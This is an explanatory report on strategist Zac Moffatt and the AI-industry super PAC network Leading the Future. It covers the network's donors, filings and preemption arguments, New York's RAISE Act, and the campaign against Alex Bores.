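# Zac Moffatt and the Leading the Future super PAC against state AI rules

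## Who Zac Moffatt is and how Leading the Future was set up

Zac Moffatt is an American Republican political strategist who made his name in digital campaigning. Since August 2025 he and Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, have run Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by investors and executives in the AI industry. The network wants one national set of AI rules in place of separate state laws. It spends to elect candidates who agree and to defeat some who do not, most prominently Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state AI safety law. A rival network, Public First, backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

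The main organisation in Moffatt's network is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The network also includes a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, an advocacy group that may do some political work and does not have to disclose its donors.

### Moffatt's career

After Michael Bloomberg was elected mayor of New York in 2001, Moffatt served as his associate chief of staff, according to *Zac Moffatt*, a short biography from George Washington University. He then worked on the 2004 Republican National Convention, and before 2009 he held posts at the Maryland Republican Party, the Republican National Committee and Freedom's Watch, a conservative advocacy group.

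In 2009 Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a digital strategy and marketing firm. Two years later he became digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, where he managed more than 150 people and a budget of over $100 million, according to biographies written to promote him.

The firm's political clients were Republican: the party's Senate and House campaign committees, Speaker Paul Ryan, and the outside spending group American Crossroads. It also advised the pro-Trump super PAC America First Action, according to dot.LA's *Meta Reportedly Paid Consulting Firm to Target TikTok*, so Moffatt's company had super PAC clients well before he ran one. Its corporate clients have included FedEx, General Dynamics, IBM, Gillette, Target and Meta.

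Moffatt was chief executive of Targeted Victory when Leading the Future launched. He has since become global chair of communications and advocacy at its parent company, the marketing group Stagwell. Stagwell's profile *Zac Moffatt* lists eight firms under him, including the pollster HarrisX and the public affairs firm SKDK, and lists Leading the Future among his achievements.

### The work for Meta against TikTok

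The best-documented dispute over his firm's methods dates from March 2022, when Taylor Lorenz and Drew Harwell of The Washington Post reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, was paying Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the report as *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022).

The reporters worked from internal emails. In one, a director at the firm wrote that it needed to present TikTok as "the real threat" while Meta was "the current punching bag". In another, a staff member offered a "bonus point" for suggesting that legislators and state attorneys general were focused on the wrong bills. The firm hired dozens of local public relations companies, placed opinion pieces and letters in regional newspapers, and circulated a document called "Bad TikTok Clips" so that local operatives could pitch its stories to reporters.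 Two of the stories were about supposed TikTok crazes for vandalising schools and slapping teachers, rumours that other journalists had traced to Facebook.

Moffatt answered the same day in a Twitter thread, which Mediaite's *CEO Shreds Washington Post Reporting on His Firm's Alleged Smear Campaign* (2022) reproduced. He called key points of the story "simply false". He wrote that the people who signed the letters had written their own words and knew of Meta's involvement, and that the Post had itself covered the crazes it now called rumours. He added that he was proud of the firm's work "to highlight the dangers of TikTok". He also complained that the Post had never replied to the firm. Lorenz disputed this, writing that she had sent the last email in their exchange and had given him her number.

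Moffatt's reply left a good deal of the report unrebutted. He did not dispute the emails, and he acknowledged them in one line of the thread ("We emailed *their own* reporting!"). It was fair to criticise the Post for having run stories about the crazes, but that has no bearing on where the rumours began. The two sides were partly addressing different questions about the letters. Moffatt wrote about what the letter writers knew, whereas Lorenz and Harwell were concerned with what readers knew, having reported that published letters praising Facebook did not mention the firm.

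Critics brought the episode up again when Leading the Future appeared. *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI, described it as "misleading ad campaigns". That description is imprecise, because the Post wrote about letters, opinion pieces and pitches to reporters.

### The launch

Leading the Future launched publicly in the last week of August 2025. Earlier that summer, the Senate had struck out a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had supported. The announcement, carried by a business site as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), listed the group's backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.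 The group planned to start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

In a joint statement to The Wall Street Journal, Moffatt and Vlasto warned of "a vast force" trying to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". They said their own network would be "the counterforce going into next year" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead*).

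The idea had been under discussion for months. Transformer quoted the Journal's report as saying that OpenAI's Chris Lehane was "involved in initial conversations" about the need for industry-friendly policies. *The Shell Game*, Maio's polemic against OpenAI's part in the affair, adds from the same report that Brockman and Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, took part.

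Accounts differ on what Lehane did after those conversations. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog hostile to the industry, credits him with setting up the super PAC as one of his first acts at OpenAI. That is a much larger role than "initial conversations", though Lehane had joined the company a full year before the launch. According to Maio, Lehane has called Leading the Future "an independent thing that runs on its own". On 1 June 2026 OpenAI said that it does not direct the network's activities "or have visibility into their operations".

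That statement could be consistent with the Journal's story, although Revolving Door Project sees a contradiction. An executive can join early talks about a group that his company later has no role in running. Maio also cites a report by The Information that Lehane "provides informal advice" to the super PAC, which is harder to reconcile with "no visibility."

### Fairshake as the model

The founders had a model in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, where Vlasto was spokesman and media strategist. He had earlier been press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York, so he brought Democratic connections to match Moffatt's Republican ones. He stayed at Fairshake after taking the new job, and Politico was still quoting him as its spokesman in January 2026, according to Maio. The two ventures also share donors. Marc Andreessen and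 Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $70 million to crypto super PACs in the previous election cycle, by the Brennan Center's count. Lehane sits on the board of Coinbase, the crypto exchange that was one of Fairshake's main funders.

Fairshake raised a very large sum, let politicians know about it, and then helped friends and punished opponents in both parties. "If you are anti we will tear you apart," a person familiar with the approach told The New Yorker, as quoted by Transformer. The advertisements often didn't mention cryptocurrency, because they were meant to threaten a politician's re-election and used whatever message would work against that politician. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio.

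Transformer puts the group's spending that year at about $135 million and reports that it won almost all the races it entered. (An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office says $200 million.) The win rate does not prove that the money decided the races, since a committee can choose candidates who were going to win anyway. But Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency, which drew the attention of other industries. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) concludes that the AI donors are "closely tracking" the crypto model.

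### The parts of the network

Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. They pay for "independent expenditures", meaning advertisements and other messages for or against a candidate that no candidate helps plan. They can accept unlimited donations but must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4) usually doesn't have to, which makes it useful to donors who want to stay anonymous.

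Moffatt and Vlasto's network uses both forms, and it divides the work as follows:

- Leading the Future, the lead super PAC, collects the large donations and passes money on. It had made no independent expenditures of its own by June 2026, as Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) records.
- Think Big spends in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Fairshake has the same pair of party affiliates.
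- American Mission Florida is a committee for state politics.
- Build American AI is the 501(c)(4), which advertises on policy. The launch announcement also gave the network's nonprofits the jobs of developing policy, scoring legislators on their votes and organising supporters.
- Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favour data centres, arrived only in the autumn of 2026.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a campaign-finance database, notes that the split by party lets the network support Democrats and Republicans at once. The split also means that a voter who sees a "Think Big" advertisement in a Democratic primary would have to look up the filings to find that Andreessen Horowitz is behind it.

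The spending is harder to trace than the funding. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million in all, to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations were registered on the same day and listed mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The complaint alleges that this arrangement hides which firms make the advertisements.

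It is equally hard to tell what Moffatt earns from the work, if anything. In its first two reports, the lead super PAC listed no payments to Targeted Victory or to Vlasto's firm, Bamberger & Vlasto. It paid about $665,000 of its $891,000 in running costs to Prusik Partners, a company in Henderson, Nevada, for management and strategy consulting and legal fees, among other things. A super PAC does not have to report whom such a company pays in turn.

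### Who gave, and how much

The launch announcement spoke of more than $100 million "already committed". A commitment is a promise, and the FEC counts only money that arrives. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August to December 2025, and its next quarterly filing, *Itemized Receipts* (2026), list these contributions to the lead super PAC:

| Date | Donor | Amount |
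|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | $25,000,000 |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | $12,500,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | $12,500,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz | $25,000,000 |

The total is $75.1 million, two thirds of it from Andreessen Horowitz. The filings attribute each of the firm's payments half to Andreessen and half to Horowitz, which is why some lists show the two men as the donors. Of the other backers named at the launch, Conway gave $500,000 in October 2025, but not to the lead committee. Neither he nor Lonsdale appears in that committee's report for those months. Vlasto has said that Lonsdale's money went to American Mission.

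OpenAI appears in these reports only as Greg Brockman's employer, which the FEC asks every individual donor to list. The $25 million was the couple's own money. Citation Needed's database groups donations by company, so it shows an AI company giving $25 million, and a reader could easily mistake this for a corporate gift. OpenAI has said that it would not donate to political committees because it wants direct oversight of its political spending. Brockman himself has made the distinction less clear by telling WIRED that his giving served a mission that "transcends companies and corporate frameworks". OpenAI was not the legal donor, but it is reasonable to ask whether a company's president can give this much, on this subject, as a purely private citizen.

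The network claims to have raised far more than its filings show. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, when its super PACs had reported $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that by April 2026 the network claimed more than $140 million. Some of the difference may be in Build American AI, a nonprofit whose donors outsiders can't check. The lead super PAC gave it only $500,000 in the period to March 2026.

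Unpaid pledges probably account for some of it too. Between the two announcements, the claimed total rose by about $15 million, although the super PACs took in $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz alone. If the network had already held all $125 million in December, the April figure should have been at least $150 million.

The Brockmans pledged $50 million, according to the Brennan Center, and paid half. Stan (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, that Greg Brockman had since told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give the other $25 million and had called the matter "so much of a distraction".

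By then the lead super PAC was drawing on its reserves. It moved $20 million to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter of 2026 and ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) found that it reported no new donations from July to September, based on filings released three weeks before the election.

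## The campaign for one national AI law

Leading the Future wants a national AI law that would override state laws on the same subject (federal preemption). Supporters argue that different rules in different states raise companies' compliance costs, especially for small companies, and that China gains if compliance slows American developers down. They conclude that Congress should set one standard for the whole country.

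Moffatt has mostly made this argument briefly and alongside Vlasto, as in their launch statement about a "patchwork". When they set up Build American AI, they promised to challenge misinformation from "ideological groups trying to undermine the nation's ability to lead", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. These campaign statements leave out most of the reasoning. Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest donor, has published a fuller version. The firm does not speak for Moffatt, but it also calls the problem a "patchwork" and wants the same remedy.

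### The patchwork argument

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) explains its thinking in *Who Regulates AI?*, a recorded conversation with an introduction by the firm. By the firm's count, states introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. It objects mainly to bills about how developers build models, because models cross state lines and one large state that regulates their design "could set the rules for the nation". The firm would let states punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, and leave rules on development to Congress. Its guest, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, compared AI to cars, saying that California may choose its own speed limits but that letting it redesign the engine would lead to "nationwide chaos".

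The number of bills makes the problem look bigger than it is. Most bills never pass, and Frazier said in the same conversation that the "vast majority" of the bills were narrow and dealt with matters states are entitled to handle. He objected to a few measures, naming Colorado's SB 205 and, more tentatively, California's SB 53.

The worry about compliance costs is also in some tension with the worry that one state will set rules for the rest. If California's rules end up governing the whole country, companies face a single standard in practice, and the objection is that California chose it. Compliance costs multiply only when several states make rules that conflict or that each require separate paperwork.

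Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, said in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) that the firm focuses on "Little Tech", meaning startups and other small companies, and that a patchwork of state laws would be especially hard for them. This is plausible in general, because reading a statute and hiring a lawyer may cost a company of ten people nearly as much as a company of ten thousand, so the small company pays far more relative to its sales.

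But legislators wrote the best-known state safety laws with big developers in mind. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, covers the largest AI companies, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, a reprint of a CNBC report. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a startup well below that threshold has little to comply with. a16z could reply that startups build on other companies' models, so a burden on a large developer reaches them through higher prices or delays. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than the one about paperwork. The argument about small firms is stronger against Colorado's SB 205, which as passed in 2024 applied to developers of any size that made "high-risk" systems.

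Perault told Marketplace in February 2025 that the United States was at "a Sputnik moment" after the release of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that had startled American investors a few weeks earlier. a16z adds that China is moving fast to standardise and scale while American developers work through conflicting state laws. DeepSeek is poor evidence for this argument. California and New York had not yet enacted their safety laws when it was released, so those laws can't explain how a Chinese company caught up. The firm's summary of its case also gives no estimate of how much time or money anyone has lost to state rules.

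The China argument also fits awkwardly with the one about small firms. The companies competing with China to build the most advanced models are mostly very large and can afford lawyers, so compliance costs are much less of a concern in that contest unless startups matter a good deal to it. Perault thinks they do, and described them as "at the cutting edge of innovation".

### Acting before Congress does

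Bores agrees with the network's goal, at least in principle, and told CNBC in November 2025 that "we should eventually have a federal AI standard". But he disagreed with blocking state laws first, and asked whether Washington should "stop the states from making any progress before the feds have solved the problem".

Perault said that state legislators see an inactive Congress and feel a duty to step in, but that Congress's failure to act does not expand a state's powers. The firm bases this argument on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress authority over trade between states.

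That clause plainly allows Congress to override state AI laws, but it is much less clear that it forbids those laws when Congress has not acted. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state, even though most of the farms it affected were elsewhere. If states already lacked the power to regulate AI development, the industry could win in court and would have little need for an act of Congress.

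Safety advocates and state legislators worry that Congress will cancel the state rules and put nothing in their place. Stimson Center's *AI Regulation*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that many supporters of the 2025 moratorium saw it as a temporary measure until Congress wrote a comprehensive law. It also judges such a law highly unlikely in the near future, partly because of lobbying by "companies like Andreessen's", which would mean that some of the industry was helping to prevent the law that the industry was asking states to wait for.

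The network says it does want rules. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch that it supported "sensible guardrails" that would preserve innovation and keep the country competitive with China. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, has called for "a uniform national approach". In these statements, neither Leamer nor the network named a duty for developers, an agency to enforce it or a penalty for breaking it. a16z has been clearer about who should regulate AI than about what the rules should be.

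The network rarely spells it out, but uniform rules for companies require a federal law that sets a ceiling, which states may not exceed. A law that set only a floor would let states add stricter rules, leaving the patchwork in place. Agreeing that Congress should act therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because someone who shares Bores's wish for a federal standard could still want states to be free to go further.

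### The fight in Washington

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium. Perault later said he could see why the word "moratorium" put state legislators off, since they had won office to pass laws.

In November, people familiar with the talks told CNBC that supporters next planned to insert preemption into one of the spending bills that Congress had to pass. A draft executive order was also circulating that proposed an "AI Litigation Task Force" and threatened to withhold federal funding from states. The spending-bill plan failed, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an order that used both of the draft's methods. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law and put pressure on the state through grants, but it cannot repeal the law, so the network still needed Congress for the result it wanted.

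In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework for AI, which did not by itself override any state law. Alliance for the Future, a group with views close to the network's, praised the framework in *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* for protecting people from "real harms, not speculative or imaginary ones". State safety laws for the most advanced models deal largely with disasters that have not happened, so a standard limited to proven harms would exclude much of what they cover.

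Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on 4 June 2026. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would freeze state laws on AI development and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

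The draft partly met the objection about a gap. It offered federal duties in place of the state ones, and its freeze would last three years instead of the moratorium's ten. But House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Roll Call also quoted a safety group's view that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said in its newsletter *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The group argued that states would lose child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws as well as rules on catastrophic risk. This is a broader reading than that of Tech Times, which referred to "AI development laws". A ban only on state rules for building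 models would leave states free to punish fraud or discrimination, much as a16z proposes. A broader ban could remove those powers too.

A tougher proposal followed in the Senate. In September 2026, Reuters reported on a draft that would override state AI laws and place a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. It would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would give the network its single national standard, but it could burden large developers more than the state laws it replaced. The demand for one standard therefore leaves largely open how strict that standard should be.

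Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had by then introduced dozens of AI bills. None that would override state AI laws had become law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, though the new Congress might produce a federal standard along with tougher oversight. If it does, the network may face a standard written largely by Democrats, whose House members rejected the June draft.

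### Build American AI's campaign

A person familiar with Build American AI's plans told Axios in 2025 that the group would spend at least $10 million on ads by the following spring.

The group announced a $10 million campaign in late November 2025, while Republicans were discussing the spending bill. According to a memo seen by CNBC, it planned television, digital and social media advertising, and 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. The campaign was aimed at Congress, as Trump was already on the group's side. Six days before the announcement, he had called on social media for "one Federal Standard", and Leamer had posted a picture of himself at the White House the same day.

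Leamer said there was "broad public demand" for Congress to act. As evidence of support, the network has pointed to the more than 500,000 people who had signed up with Build American AI by early 2026. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found, from Google and Meta's own advertising data, that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or roughly a dollar a name. Advocacy groups commonly buy advertisements to find supporters, and the people who signed up may well have meant it. But finding half a million sympathisers through advertising in a very large country falls far short of showing broad demand.

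The Tech Oversight Project published a survey of Obernolte's and Trahan's districts in which majorities opposed weakening state laws on chatbot safety and catastrophic risk. This survey also deserves some caution, because an opponent of the bill commissioned it and answers to questions like these depend heavily on the wording.

### The paid influencers

In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz, who had co-written the 2022 report on Targeted Victory's work for Meta, published a WIRED story about Build American AI. Marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's warnings about Chinese AI. Lorenz had received an offer herself, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, which quotes the story's main passages. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, told her the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting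 China's progress as a serious risk to Americans. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested themes.

The offers are the best-documented part of the story. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) also calls the resulting videos "undisclosed" advertisements. If influencers hid the payments, that would be more serious than the hiring itself, but a press release from an opponent is weak evidence of how each video was labelled. The Tech Oversight Project also says that the agencies cultivated "left-of-center" influencers. That tactic would make sense, since warnings about China from a group with Trump's support might not persuade those influencers' followers.

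As Lorenz described it, the pitch was about China, not state laws. A viewer could hear part of the network's argument without learning what the argument was meant to support.

OpenAI told WIRED that it had "not provided funding or any other support" to Build American AI or Leading the Future. According to Obsolete, Leamer contradicted this in June, when he referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI denied it again.

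### Acutus

A week before the WIRED story, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies, published *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, an investigation of a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had sent him a suspicious interview request from a reporter named "Michael Chen", and Johnston could find no trace of Chen.

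He ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which classed 69% of them as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but he found better evidence in the site's public code, which included a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Editorial checks took a median of 44 seconds per article. The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 articles "needs_revision", and the operators published them anyway. Together, these findings are strong evidence that software wrote most of the site and probably conducted its interviews.

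The evidence about who was behind Acutus is thinner. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Novus lists Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory, as a client. Johnston also found that the site's articles on AI, about 15% of the total, made arguments similar to the network's. But other articles suited different interests, including drug companies and Republican Senate candidates, and Novus also lists the drug industry's trade group as a client. One firm could have used the site to serve many clients.

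Johnston's headline said the super PAC "appears to be funding" Acutus, but his article said more cautiously that the PAC "may be using" the site. *Bleeding the Future*, QuitGPT's campaign page against the network, links to a later version of the headline that also says "using", though the page still alleges funding. Futurism called the connection "not a smoking gun", which was fair at the time.

The network then replied on social media that it had not known of the platform and did not use it, but that a third-party vendor appeared to have used it "without our knowledge". It had ended its relationship with the vendor.

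This reply connected the network to Acutus more firmly than Johnston's trail of clients had. It acknowledged that a contractor of the network had apparently used an AI-written news site, but did not specify which contractor or why. In August, Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) still identified Novus as the firm most directly tied to the site. Johnston's report contains no evidence that Moffatt knew about it. The network can fairly deny having ordered the work, but it chose its vendors and was responsible for supervising them.

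### The "Jonathan Doomer" account

In June 2026 Lorenz and Johnston together reported links between Build American AI and two anonymous X accounts. One, "Doomers are dumb", attacked people who warn about AI. ("Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.) The other, "John Doomer" (@JonathanDoomer), posed as one of those people.

Obsolete quotes their description of the Doomer account's posts. One, published two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". In another, the account boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centre cooling. People associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for the attack. If the network was behind the account, it was helping to produce the rhetoric that its allies blamed on critics.

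It is harder to establish how close the link was. In its headline, the Tech Oversight Project accuses Leading the Future of "funding" false calls for violence, but in the text it describes accounts "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. That wording could also describe a contractor or an enthusiastic ally acting alone. The group also says that almost all the accounts' amplification came from the network's affiliates, including Vlasto. Sharing a post shows that someone approves of it and perhaps knows the account, but not who wrote it or who paid. Neither Obsolete nor the Tech Oversight Project connects Moffatt personally with the accounts or reports a reply from the network about them.

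## The attempt to defeat Alex Bores in New York

While Republicans in Washington looked for a way to block state AI laws, Moffatt and Vlasto targeted Alex Bores, who had written one, the RAISE Act, and sponsored it in the New York State Assembly. Bores represented part of Manhattan. He had a master's degree in computer science and had worked at the data analytics company Palantir and then at startups. In autumn 2025 he entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district, a Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving after more than 30 years. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary, on 23 June 2026, would in effect choose its next member of Congress.

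### The RAISE Act

Bores drafted the bill, and Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, sponsored it in the state Senate. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, Bores consulted OpenAI and Anthropic on the drafts and removed a requirement for outside safety audits, which he said the industry refused to accept. Both houses passed the bill by large margins in June 2025.

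The text they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train "frontier models". The term covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and some cheaper models derived from them. Before releasing one, a company had to write a safety plan, publish it with redactions, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also could not release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

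Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but she also negotiated a second act to rewrite it. She signed that one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature repealed the original article and put a new one in its place:

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
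| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm the law is meant to prevent | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments |
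| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The act's largest loss was its ban on releasing models that are too dangerous. New York can now penalise a company for failing to publish a safety plan, breaking its own plan, hiding an incident or making misleading statements about risk.

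The amendments also narrowed the definition of an incident. The original bill required a company to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury.

Some of the changes made the law stricter. They lowered the casualty threshold, gave a new state office the power to write rules, and required large developers to send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the law is weaker overall. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, Gounardes's announcement, says the act "increases fines" to $3 million for repeat violations, though his own bill had set that figure at $30 million. The fines are an increase only compared with California's SB 53, which also gives companies 15 days to report an incident,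 while New York's act gives them 72 hours.

The amended act also resembles SB 53 in other ways, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The two laws now place similar duties on largely the same companies, which weakens the network's complaint about a patchwork, at least in their case. New York's new office may also let developers meet the incident-reporting rule by following an equivalent federal standard.

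### Naming the first target

Moffatt and Vlasto announced on 17 November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, that Bores would be their first target. In a joint statement they called the act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. They also said that bills like it would limit economic growth and leave users open to foreign manipulation. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*, a reprint of a CNBC story, quotes the statement at length, but in the quoted parts Moffatt and Vlasto don't explain how publishing a safety plan would expose anyone to foreign manipulation.

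Bores answered that he had two patents and had worked in technology for nearly a decade. If the network was scared of being regulated by people who understood the business, he said, "they are telling on themselves". Later that morning he used the attack to ask for donations.

TechCrunch reported that Moffatt and Vlasto had told Politico they would work on a "multibillion-dollar" effort to sink Bores's campaign. That figure is almost certainly wrong. The whole network claimed little more than $100 million at the time and went on to spend about $8 million against him, which would fit "multimillion-dollar."

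After the joint statement, Vlasto did most of the public explaining. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), he said that Bores was a tool of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members fear that AI could threaten human survival. Bores replied, "It sounds like they're searching for a boogeyman."

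Vlasto had some basis for suggesting a connection. In the last quarter of 2025, Bores took about $420,000 from donors linked to AI safety groups, many of which grew out of effective altruism, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). He took another $364,000 from employees of the major AI labs. Together, these were more than a third of the $2.2 million he raised that year. But donors usually give to candidates who already agree with them, and these donations came months after the bill had passed, so they are poor evidence that he was acting on anyone's behalf.

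### The advertisements

The network released its first ad in December, amid rumours that Hochul might weaken the RAISE Act. The 42-second ad was about the bill, which the network said would "crush innovation", cost New York jobs and fail to keep people safe. It also showed Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who funded effective altruist causes before his fraud conviction. "I think I put him in an orange jumpsuit," Vlasto said of the image. He wanted to present Bores as an "outlier" from a bipartisan group of sensible people.

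Six weeks later the network changed the subject and ran a 30-second ad accusing Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores had worked at Palantir, an ICE contractor, from 2014 to 2019, and in his last year and a half there he helped lead its partnerships with the federal government. He says he never worked on the ICE contract and left because he objected to it. He sent the network a cease-and-desist letter alleging it had made false statements about his work.

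The network spent $1 million on the Palantir ad, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*. The network's filings showed about $1.3 million in total spending against him by mid-February, so most of the early money probably went to ads about immigration enforcement rather than AI. Vlasto explained that Palantir would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that "we're going to run the campaign that's most effective". ICE agents had recently killed someone in Minnesota, and their raids were leading the news.

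Critics objected that Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's founding backers, had co-founded Palantir. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the network as "a PAC sponsored by Palantir". That is inaccurate, since Lonsdale is a private donor and Palantir is not among the network's announced backers. Vlasto has also said Lonsdale's money went to the network's Republican arm, which would mean it did not pay for ads in a Democratic primary.

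The charge of hypocrisy still holds after those corrections. The network took money from one of Palantir's founders while attacking Bores for having worked there, and it has never campaigned against the company's work for ICE. This suggests that the network chose the issue for its effect on voters. It doesn't make the ad false, and a voter who dislikes Palantir could reasonably hold Bores's years there against him, whoever raised the matter.

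The December ad was almost entirely about AI safety, contrary to the same forum post's claim that the ads avoided the subject because the network's position on it was so unpopular. The claim fits the later ads better, including a social media spot in February about Palantir employees who had donated to Bores.

### Spending on both sides

Public First, the rival network that favours stronger AI safeguards, began supporting Bores in February with an initial $450,000. Bloomberg reported the figure, and TechCrunch repeated it in *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*. In its ad, the network told voters that "right-wing billionaires" thought they could buy the seat.

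By the end, Bores's supporters had spent far more than his opponents. The published totals differ mainly because they cover different groups and dates. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, counted the money six days before the vote. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted it three days after the vote, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, looked back in November.

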